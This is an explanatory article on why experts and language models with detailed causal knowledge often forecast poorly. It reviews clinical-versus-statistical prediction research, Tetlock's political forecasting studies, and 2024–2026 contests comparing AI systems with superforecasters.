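# Why detailed causal knowledge often fails to produce accurate forecasts, in human experts and language models

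## The gap between knowing a subject and predicting it

The process-performance gap is the difference between how much someone knows and can explain about a subject and how accurately they predict its outcomes. Psychologists have measured it in human experts since the 1950s. Researchers now look for it in language models too, because the models can explain almost any subject in causal detail and people ask them for forecasts.

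*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. The doctors coded the features they saw in each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with actual survival times. The correlations were close to zero, and some had the wrong sign. Yet the features the doctors had coded did predict survival in a multiple regression, a formula that gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. The regression had an advantage because its weights were fitted to the survival times. Still, the doctors had identified features that predicted survival, and their overall ratings were almost useless for predicting it.

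### Two traditions of research on experts

*The process-performance paradox in expert judgment* (Camerer and Johnson, 1991) generalizes from cases like these and asks how experts can know so much and predict so badly. It opens with a hypothetical case. A fatal disease has no cure, but an expensive drug keeps patients alive, and Congress wants the drug to go to the patients whose lives it can extend the longest. Only a few specialists can predict who those patients are, and they would rather be searching for the cure. Congress is asking people who understand the disease to do a different task, which is to predict which patients will outlive others.

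Two groups of researchers had by then come to opposite views of experts. Cognitive scientists studied how experts think and found a lot to admire. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, trace this work back to Adriaan de Groot, who asked chess players to think aloud about their next move. Masters quickly came up with a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves with less direction. William Chase and Herbert Simon later showed players a board for a moment and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Masters did much better than novices when the position could have come from a real game, but not when the pieces were placed at random. Researchers found similar differences in other fields. Physicists approach a problem through the principle that governs it, such as conservation of momentum, while beginners focus on the objects in it, such as an inclined plane.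 Experienced firefighters think about what caused a fire and what it may do next, while novices think about its colour and heat. These experts all have schemas, mental structures that tie facts together by cause and effect, and this is roughly what "detailed causal knowledge" means in a person.

Decision researchers focused less on how experts think than on how accurately they predict. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary of Camerer and Johnson's review, statistical formulas quite often predicted more accurately than experts, and professional experience often did not improve accuracy. Training improved prediction in some fields, but further years of practice did not. In some kinds of clinical assessment, for example, professionals and graduate students both outperformed novices but did not differ from each other. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at detecting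 lesions in abnormal lungs.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Camerer and Johnson define an expert as anyone with experience making predictions in a field and some professional or social credentials, whether or not the predictions are accurate. Larrick and Feiler reserve the term for people whose knowledge leads to superior performance that they can reproduce, so someone who predicts no better than a student would not qualify. Researchers also studied different domains, which Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued was why the two literatures disagreed. Experts do better in physics, for example, than in clinical psychology. Larrick and Feiler report that a consensus has since formed that expertise exists but emerges only under certain conditions.

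Neither point explains the result of the Hodgkin's study, however. The same doctors looked at the same biopsies, and their codings predicted survival while their ratings did not. The error therefore arose as they turned the evidence into a rating. Camerer and Johnson suspected that the cause was configural rules, in which the meaning of one piece of information depends on the value of another.

### The same question for language models

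Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that really came next more probable. Textbooks, case reports and post-mortems are full of causal explanation, so a model trained on them becomes very good at producing it. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on rewards for good ones. None of this training requires the model to predict future events correctly, though developers can add training that does.

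A language model writes a forecast one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. Many models write out their reasoning before the answer, so this reasoning trace can change the answer. The trace may still omit things that shaped the answer, because much of the computation happens in the model's internal numbers and never appears as words. The model also writes its probability as text, producing "70%" in the same way as the words around it. When the forecast is for a quantity rather than a yes-or-no event, researchers can ask for several points on a range. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) asked for five, from a value that the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below to one that it had a 90% chance of falling below.

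Language models now forecast public events about as accurately as the best human forecasters, so the gap between their knowledge and their predictions appears in particular cases rather than as a general inability to predict. Merrill and colleagues gave models monthly consumer prices from 12 episodes of hyperinflation, and the more capable models produced the worse forecasts. Telling the models what the numbers were did not help. When the researchers asked about the episodes directly, models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 probes, so ignorance does not explain the poor forecasts. One trace from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, correctly includes the point that a currency reform could stabilise Brazilian prices of the late 1980s. The model followed the trend anyway, and its central forecasts were roughly seven million times too high. Merrill and colleagues chose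 these episodes because the growth in them was known to have broken, so their results do not show how often models fail like this in ordinary use.

### Knowledge, explanation, accuracy and confidence

These four can occur separately, but they are easy to treat as one thing because a good expert has all of them. Most of the confusion about expert forecasts starts with this mistake.

A person or model may state a fact correctly when asked, which is how knowledge is measured here, but not use it when making a prediction. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, with and without background notes from experts. It also tests a shortened version of the notes that leaves out every point the models had already shown they knew. Nearly all the models predicted more accurately with the full notes, even though these added only points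 they already knew. When the models wrote their own notes, they often predicted less accurately than with no notes.

An explanation is good if it is coherent, specific and well supported, and a reader can judge that before the outcome is known. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, and perhaps eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour but whose predictions bear no relation to what happens. Conversely, skilled people often cannot explain how they do what they do, because practice has turned the steps into habit. In a study of skin diagnosis that Larrick and Feiler describe, trainee doctors became more accurate when they read a list of the visible features before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists became less accurate, because the written list interfered with their skill at diagnosing by sight.

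Accuracy is how close predictions come to outcomes, and confidence is how sure the forecaster is. Larrick and Feiler write that when people are 90% confident of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time.

### Simple rules and how to score a forecast

To measure what knowledge adds to a forecast, researchers compare the forecast with one made by a simple rule. One such rule is to predict the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in similar cases. If 5% of comparable firms go bankrupt in a year, the rule gives every firm a 5% chance of bankruptcy. Another rule is to predict no change, so that next month's forecast is this month's figure. A third is to copy a market price, using the odds at which people are betting on an event as its probability.

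Decision researchers have used the linear model more than any other rule. It multiplies each of several cues, pieces of information that may help predict an outcome, by a fixed weight and adds the results. Dawes proposed a very crude one that predicts whether a couple is happy from the rate at which they make love minus the rate at which they fight, so its weights are plus one and minus one. Among 42 couples who had kept a record, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, but only two of the 30 happy couples did. A model of the judge is a linear model whose weights come from a person's past judgments instead of from outcomes. It imitates the person's answers but doesn't have to describe how they reached them.

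Predicting the base rate or "no change" requires no understanding of the particular case, so a forecaster who cannot beat these rules has added nothing by understanding it. A linear model uses expert knowledge, since experts usually choose its cues, and a market price combines what many people know. Losing to a market is therefore a less serious failure than losing to the base rate.

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts:

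$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

*p* is the forecast probability, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better; a perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the forecasts are ordered. It is the probability that a method ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, so 1 is perfect ordering and 0.5 is guessing.

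Suppose an analyst knows three countries well and forecasts the chance that each will have a currency crisis this year. Only country A has one.

| Forecaster | A (crisis) | B (no crisis) | C (no crisis) | Average forecast | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 1.0 |
| Base rate of one in three | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
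| Analyst's numbers, halved | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 1.0 |

The analyst's squared errors are 0.01, 0.64 and 0.36, which average 0.34. The base rate's errors are 0.44, 0.11 and 0.11, for a much better average of 0.22. Yet the analyst ranked the one country that had a crisis above the other two, which is a perfect AUROC, while the base rate gave all three the same probability. The analyst scored worse because of poor calibration, with forecasts that averaged 77% when only 33% of the countries had a crisis. Halving every forecast would preserve the ranking and beat the base rate. (Three cases are far too few to judge calibration in practice, which takes many forecasts at each level of probability.) An expert can thus know something real about which cases are in danger and still score worse than a base rate that uses no information about the individual cases.

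Whether a gap appears can depend on the choice of score. In simulated worlds from a strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models earned better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions. But on matched questions about the underlying quantities, scored over the whole range of possible values, the more capable models did worse at the longest horizon.

### Faithfulness and diagnostic value

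People and models often give a rationale, or written explanation, with a forecast, and a reasoning trace can serve the same purpose. Either is faithful to the extent that it reports what actually produced the answer. Its diagnostic value is how much it tells a reader about whether the forecast is accurate. An auditor who wants to know why a bank's model turned down a loan needs faithfulness, while someone choosing between two forecasts needs diagnostic value and may not care how the forecasts were produced.

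Each can exist without the other, as these invented forecasters show.

| | Has diagnostic value | Has no diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | A forecaster uses a base rate and reports how many past cases lie behind it. The forecasts with more cases behind them turn out more accurate. | An astrologer applies the rules of astrology and reports them exactly. Hits and misses come with the same sort of text. |
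| **Not faithful** | A forecaster copies a market price and makes up reasons from the news. The reasons are fuller for events that get heavy coverage, and the price is more accurate there too. | A forecaster guesses and then writes an equally polished story for every guess. |

Diagnostic value is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single text. The astrologer's rationales do not help anyone choose among the astrologer's own predictions, but they would be quite informative in a set that also included economists' forecasts. Researchers measure diagnostic value by scoring many explanations and comparing the scores with results. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) does this for 55,463 tournament forecasts. The method does not require knowing how any forecaster actually reasoned, whereas a test of faithfulness has to examine that reasoning, or at least find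 a contradiction in the explanation.

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 twenty small tasks, each with 60 labelled points on a plane. They asked it to label new points and state the rule it had used, then drew the boundary that the rule implied. The labels and the rule both matched the true pattern in 6 tasks, and both were wrong in 10. In the other 4, the labels largely matched but the rule did not, so the stated rule is very unlikely to have produced the labels.

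Even the 6 successes do not show that the model used the rules it stated. Across all twenty tasks, its labels agreed 91% of the time with a method that simply copies the label of the nearest example, so even when it stated a correct rule about circles, it may have been doing something closer to copying. The labels were right in all 6 tasks where the stated rule was right, and in 4 of the 14 where it was wrong. But a reader would have to know the true pattern already to tell which rules were right, and would then not need the model's predictions.

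## How experts score against simple rules

The regression that beat the doctors in the Hodgkin's study had an unfair advantage, because its weights were fitted to the survival times it was predicting. Psychologists have run fairer comparisons since at least the 1940s, with clinicians, recruiters, political analysts and social scientists. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as a person thinking the case over informally, sometimes with colleagues, and the mechanical method as a fixed procedure, such as an equation, that turns the data into a prediction. "Clinical" applies to any judge who works this way, including a recruiter or an admissions tutor.

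### Clinicians and their patients

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also practised psychotherapy, reviewed about 20 early studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The studies covered outcomes such as success in training or relapse into crime. The formula did at least as well as the clinician in nearly all of them. Many of the results were ties, but even then the formula had a practical advantage, because it needs no years of training and costs almost nothing to run.

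*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and four colleagues, combined 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about health and behaviour with mechanical ones. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians' predictions were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The two were about equal in the rest. Neither the clinicians' experience nor the kind of judgment made much difference to the result.

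Clinicians object that such studies deny them the information they normally use. A psychiatrist who is given only a file of test scores can't interview the patient, which is the part of the job psychiatrists are supposed to do best. If this explained why clinicians lost to simple rules, they should do better relative to the rules in studies that gave them interview material, but Grove and his colleagues found that they did worse. Because this finding compares different studies, it can't prove that interviews harm anyone's judgment, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that clinicians lost because they had no interview.

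### Hiring and admissions

Recruiters usually have plenty of information and know the job they are hiring for. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies, covering more than 2,000 workers and more than 600 students. In each study, experts and a formula both used material such as test scores, interviews and records to predict how the same kind of applicant would turn out. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

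| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as finishing the degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula's correlation is more than 50% higher than the experts'. Kuncel and colleagues estimate what this means for an employer who hires 30% of applicants. A selection system increases the share of hires who turn out to be acceptable, but the increase is about a quarter smaller when experts combine the evidence in their heads instead of using the formula. In the last row of the table, the two correlations are nearly equal, and the experts' figure comes from only 161 students.

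Kuncel and colleagues addressed the complaint about missing information more directly than Grove's meta-analysis could, because they never let a formula use information that the experts lacked. In many of the studies, the experts had more. Across the 25 samples, the experts had the higher correlation only once, in a 1964 study of 38 students. Faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with the outcome, compared with 0.54 for the formula. The faculty could also consult a measure of achievement that the formula left out, which may partly explain their better result.

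Another complaint is that researchers test formulas on the same kind of data they used to fit them. A regression chooses the weights that work best in one sample, and some of that fit is due to chance, so its accuracy drops on new people. Kuncel and colleagues left out formulas whose designers had first searched the data for the best predictors, then reduced the remaining fitted correlations by an estimate of the expected drop. The complaint has some force, because under their strictest correction the formulas' advantage vanished for two of the five outcomes, although the experts did not move ahead on either.

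In eight of the 25 samples, the formula had no fitted weights and gave every measure the same weight. It beat the experts in all eight. The correlations for these formulas averaged 0.33, about 0.11 higher than the experts' in the same studies. The advantage evidently doesn't come mainly from good weights learned from the outcomes, and a later section discusses its main source.

Defenders of experts also point out, correctly, that experts choose the cues the formulas use. In hiring, experts often produce the cues as well, since an interview score or a rating from a group exercise is itself a human judgment. Kuncel and colleagues similarly say that people collect information well but combine it badly. These contests therefore compare two ways of using what experts notice, and the experts' own way usually does worse.

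Experts can be less accurate than a formula and still be useful. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) pooled 39 studies in which an assessor examined a candidate by several methods and then gave an overall recommendation, and these recommendations had predictive value. The correlation of 0.28 in the table is also well above zero.

Another defence of expert judgment is that experts can adapt when circumstances change, while an equation keeps applying weights from the past. Kuncel and colleagues found no evidence of this in hiring, where the main dimensions of a manager's job have changed little for decades. Politics is less stable, so experts' causal knowledge should have more chance to help there.

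### Political experts, hedgehogs and foxes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years on the largest test of how experts score against simple rules, reported in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists made about 28,000 predictions. As Collins describes the method in *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes. For example, economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. A government might lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. The experts spread ten points across the outcomes to show how likely they thought each was. Tetlock scored them on calibration and discrimination, which is high when a forecaster gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

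Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with those of several rules. The crudest rule, which he compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts, gave each outcome a 33% chance. Others predicted the base rate, or extrapolated by assuming that a country's recent course would continue. The most elaborate were autoregressive models, statistical formulas that predict a quantity from its earlier values. The typical expert had a doctorate and 12 years of experience but barely beat the equal-chance rule, while the autoregressive models beat all the experts. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner add that the average expert did slightly worse than simple extrapolation.

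The experts' average score combines two groups with different styles of thinking, which Tetlock called hedgehogs and foxes after an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply a single theory to many subjects, set aside whatever does not fit it, and often call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes draw on many ideas and sources and are more willing to say "maybe". Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. They beat random guessing and sometimes the extrapolation rule, though not by much, while hedgehogs clearly did worse than both. Political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not distinguish better forecasters from worse ones.

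A hedgehog's causal explanation is often more impressive than a fox's, because it uses one principle to explain many events and yields firm conclusions. Hedgehogs may forecast badly partly because they revise their beliefs too little when events go against them. Tetlock calculated how far each expert should have moved after a surprise, given the odds the expert had put on the possible outcomes beforehand. Foxes moved 59% of the way and hedgehogs 19%, according to Collins, and in some exercises the hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction.

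An invented case gives a sense of the size of this difference. An analyst is 80% sure of a theory. The analyst expects a certain election result with a probability of 20% if the theory is right and 80% if a rival theory is right. The result then occurs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the analyst's new confidence in the theory:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5$$

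The analyst should lower their estimate from 80% to 50%. Someone who makes 59% of that change ends up at about 62%, and someone who makes 19% of it ends up at about 74%.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who otherwise admires the book, objected at Econlib (2007) that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps. Tetlock had deliberately avoided what he called "dumb questions", which any specialist would get right. The three-way format also helped the chimp, because the experts who designed the questions had already limited the choices to sensible answers. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that nobody could lose marks by predicting that the economy would grow by a million per cent, since that answer was not on the list.

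Caplan is right that a near-tie with random guessing does not show that political experts know nothing. Collins replies that experts should be compared with simple extrapolation instead, and that they did poorly against it on the same hard questions in the same format. This reply seems sound as far as it goes, but a question can be hard because the answer is beyond what specialists know, and a rule like "more of the same" may lose less accuracy on such questions than specialists do. How experts would have scored on a random sample of questions from their own fields, including the dull ones, remains unknown.

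### Social scientists and societal change

*Insights into accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) describes a more recent contest, in which experts had nearly everything their defenders ask for. Teams of researchers chose which of 12 monthly series for the United States to forecast. The series included life satisfaction, support for each of the two main parties, political polarization, and racial and gender bias. Each team received more than three years of past data and could use any method and any further information. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast the 12 months from May 2020. In the second, 120 teams forecast the last six of those months with newer data.

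The researchers scored forecasts by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which makes series with different units comparable:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{average size of the forecast errors}}{\text{average month-to-month change in the past data}}$$

A score of 1 means that the forecasts missed by as much as the "no change" rule would have missed in the past, and lower scores are better. In the first tournament, the average team scored worse than 1 in nine of the 12 series. This standard is harsh because the rule's past errors come from the calmer months before the pandemic.

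Three simple rules offer a fairer comparison because they were tested on the same disrupted year. One used the average of the past data, one a random walk (the latest value plus random changes like those seen before), and one a straight line through a randomly chosen stretch of the past. In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three rules in only one series, the stated belief that careers are for men and family is for women. In the second, they clearly beat all three in five series, all measures of racial or gender bias. Their errors on political polarization in that tournament were about twice those of the straight line.

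Beating all three rules is a demanding test, because nobody knows in advance which will do best. The scientists beat the average of the three in three series in the first tournament and seven in the second, when they had some months of pandemic data. That gave them only a modest lead over a typical simple rule, even though they, unlike the rules, had theories about how infectious disease and isolation affect well-being and prejudice, and the organisers had picked the series partly because those theories applied to them.

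Grossmann and colleagues also gave the past data to 802 members of the public. Averaged over all the series, the public and the scientists did not differ reliably in accuracy. The scientists did better on four series, but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction. *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) reports that in four other studies, psychologists also predicted the social effects of the pandemic no better than lay people did.

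The teams' methods made some difference to their accuracy. The organisers had shown every team the past data, but about half relied on theory or intuition alone, and in the first tournament their forecasts were no better than the public's. Teams that based their forecasts on the data, with or without theory, did beat the public. Simpler statistical models did better than complex ones, and allowing for the course of the pandemic or other outside events did not significantly improve accuracy.

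Several features of the study may partly explain the poor scores. The teams were volunteers and may have been worse forecasters than their colleagues, though many were well-established scholars. There were no cash prizes for accuracy, and the forecasts covered a single year that included a pandemic, which is a narrow sample. Grossmann and colleagues put more weight on how social scientists work. They usually study individuals and groups in controlled conditions, where effects may look larger than they are in a whole society, and they are trained to explain existing data.

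### Training and experience

Training and years of practice affect forecasts differently. Tetlock's experts did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, so some part of becoming an expert helps. But experts with more years of experience did no better than those with fewer, and experts did no better in their own speciality than outside it. Gardner and Tetlock conclude that the benefit of knowledge levels off early, at about the level of an attentive reader of a publication like *The Economist*, and that a doctorate or a professorship adds almost nothing after that. However, the comparison with undergraduates can't isolate the effect of training, because experts are also older and probably follow the news more closely.

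Training can even make forecasts worse. For *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*, Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991) recruited 14 undergraduates and 17 graduate students from finance classes at the University of Michigan. The graduate students had taken a median of five finance courses and the undergraduates three. Ten of the graduate students and three of the undergraduates had worked in finance or a related field. Each student forecast how the share prices of 31 companies would change over the first quarter of 1986, assigning probabilities to six ranges from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%. They did the same for earnings. They took the materials home, could look up anything they wanted, and competed for small cash prizes.

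The score was a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all six ranges, so it runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one.

| Forecaster | Share prices | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students (median) | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Undergraduates (median) | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Equal chance for every range | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Past frequency of each range | 0.73 | 0.78 |

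The students would have done better by giving every range a one-in-six chance. They would have done better still by counting how often each range occurred in the company histories the researchers gave them and using those frequencies for every stock.

The scoring rule helps explain why knowing more could hurt. A student who puts 60% on one range and 8% on each of the others scores 0.19 if that range is right and 1.23 if it is wrong. To match the equal-chances forecast, the student has to pick the right range about 38% of the time. The graduates took more of these gambles, giving probabilities that were further from equal and that varied more from company to company in ways unrelated to how the shares then performed. The two groups were about equally well calibrated on average, so this useless variation accounts for most of the difference between them. Yates and colleagues think the graduates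 had most likely learned to respond to cues that seemed predictive but weren't, but could not rule out that the cues were good and the graduates misused them.

Students who had taken more finance classes made worse price forecasts. No other background variable, including work experience, had consistently strong links to the price results. These are correlations among 31 people, though, and the study covered a single quarter, in which about 61% of the stocks rose by more than 10%. Yates and colleagues had set out to check an earlier Swedish study, which found something similar among working professionals. Only three of its 72 participants did better than they would have by assigning equal probabilities to every outcome, and the bankers did worst, behind business students and their teachers.

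Predicting share prices is also an extreme example of a task on which knowledge can't help much. If a share's price already reflects all the public information about a company, studying that information gives no advantage. That would explain why the graduates did no better than the undergraduates, but not why they did worse, or why the same pattern appeared for earnings, which depend more directly on the company itself.

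*Value of Expertise for Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2007), by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, compared 106 forecasts from experts with 169 from novices about the decisions people had made in eight real conflicts. The experts did little better than the novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. Experts with long experience were no more accurate than those with less, yet the experts were confident in their answers. The experts worked from written descriptions, so the objection about missing information is stronger here than in hiring.

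Green and Armstrong also asked novices to imagine 100 similar conflicts and say how many would end in each decision. Prompting them to think in base rates this way did not improve their forecasts. The novices had to make up the frequencies, unlike the students in Michigan, who could have counted theirs.

Grossmann and colleagues found that teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the topic or had previously taken part in forecasting competitions. Each effect accounted for 1% or less of the variation in accuracy. Teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

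## How language models score against people, markets and simple rules

Language models now take part in forecasting contests much like the one Tetlock set for political experts. Since 2024, they have forecast elections, prices and conflicts alongside skilled human forecasters, before the outcomes were known.

That last condition matters more for a model than for a person. Testing a model on past events is quicker, but its training data may cover them, or its search tool may find a page written afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of 11 analyses from the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites this risk as a reason to doubt several early claims that models had matched the best humans. In one case, a model narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. But the researchers had recalibrated the model's probabilities and not the crowd's,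 and an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result. The two main contests described here use only questions about the future.

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs a contest called ForecastBench, with new questions every two weeks. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of question in *ForecastBench*. A program generates one kind, dataset questions, by filling in a template with figures from a public database. One is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date, and others concern share prices or economic statistics. Forecasters give a probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years away.

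Market questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting sites such as Metaculus. Each needs only one probability. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, quotes one about whether Ukraine would hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. Teams with AI systems get the questions 24 hours before the deadline, too little time for people to answer them all by hand.

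ForecastBench now reports accuracy on a scale called the Brier Index:

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \times \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)$$

A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. Because forecasters answer different sets of questions, the organisers adjust the scores for question difficulty.

The human scores come from a single round in July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in past tournaments, and gave each 20 random questions from a set of 200. The superforecasters' median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the median forecasts of 500 members of the public and 0.122 for the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that time, the best models forecast about as well as the public, although they could explain far more.

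### Parity with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. A few months before, the Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* had extended the trend in a straight line and projected a later date for parity, May 2027, with a range from April 2026 to May 2028.

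"Statistically indistinguishable" means that a test did not rule out chance as the explanation for the superforecasters' lead. The Institute calculated how often chance alone would produce a lead as large as the one observed if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The result was 41% for Cassi (p = 0.41), 16% and 15% for xAI's two submissions, and 14% for Google DeepMind's. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference real.

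A result above 5% doesn't show that two forecasters are equal, because there may be too few questions to tell them apart. Of the market questions that the superforecasters answered in 2024, only 57 had resolved by August 2026. Cassi's figure fits equality well, but the figures for xAI and Google DeepMind would also be unsurprising if the superforecasters were still somewhat better. The Institute is also cautious, concluding that the results fit parity better than they fit a lead for the machines.

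The systems caught up on dataset questions first, in May 2026. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. The Institute considers market questions the better test in some ways, because dataset questions reward looking up figures and calculating base rates, tasks that suit a machine. In late June, Cassi's system became the first named one to rank above the superforecasters on market questions too.

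Harford reported in the autumn that the superforecasters scored 68.9 overall and the best specialised system scored 68.8. He points out that someone would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't. Both scores are well above what guessing would achieve but a long way from perfect.

The comparison's main weakness is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems are answering different ones in 2026. The two sets of scores can be compared only by adjusting for question difficulty, an extrapolation that the Forecasting Research Institute says "grows less reliable over time". The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

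This is the main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from July 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound and the Institute concedes it. Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked "largely alone" and hardly updated their forecasts, when discussion and updating are essential to their method. This second complaint is only partly right. According to Karger and colleagues, the round lasted nine days, and from about halfway the superforecasters could see and discuss one another's forecasts. But they could not revise their answers over weeks as news came in, as they would for a client.

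Good Judgment also argues that the Institute's examples of market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. Anyone with a sports database or climate records has most of what they need to answer them, it says, while its clients ask about new kinds of event with little data behind them. If so, the parity result covers a narrower range of questions than the headline suggests. Nobody has published a comparison on the harder questions, so it isn't known whether superforecasters would win on those.

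### Professionals against bots at Metaculus

Good Judgment also pointed to Metaculus's contests, in which human professionals had led "by a large margin". That was true of the results available in July, but the two latest seasons have been much closer.

The series, called FutureEval, includes the fresh human forecasts that ForecastBench lacks. In each season that includes the comparison, a team of proven forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answers some of the same questions as the bots during the same months. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots in spring 2026 so that the bots could not copy them. It also chose the ten bots for the machine team by their results on questions that the Pros did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. Each team combined its members' forecasts, usually by taking the median.

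*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten Pros beat the top ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The p-value was 0.935, so there is almost no evidence of a difference between the teams. In the table, a score of zero would mean that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
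|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is an estimate based on the p-value, and it is wide enough that either side could have a modest lead. The change from spring to summer is far too small to count as progress (p = 0.784), but the jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much larger than chance would explain.

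Humans do better when forecasters are compared individually rather than as teams. In summer 2026, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Individual rankings depend more on luck than the team contest does, but they suggest that the best single forecaster is still more likely to be a person. In the spring team contest, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often had larger margins on the questions they won.

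Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to anyone. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville wrote that models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters. He says these tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

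### Copying the market price

Language models can be compared with simple rules as well as with the best human forecasters. In ForecastBench's main tournament, one such rule is unusually easy to follow. Entrants can see the market's price for each market question as it stood ten days before the deadline, and can submit that price as their forecast. Good Judgment suspects that many models do little else, and notes that the forecasts of one older model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

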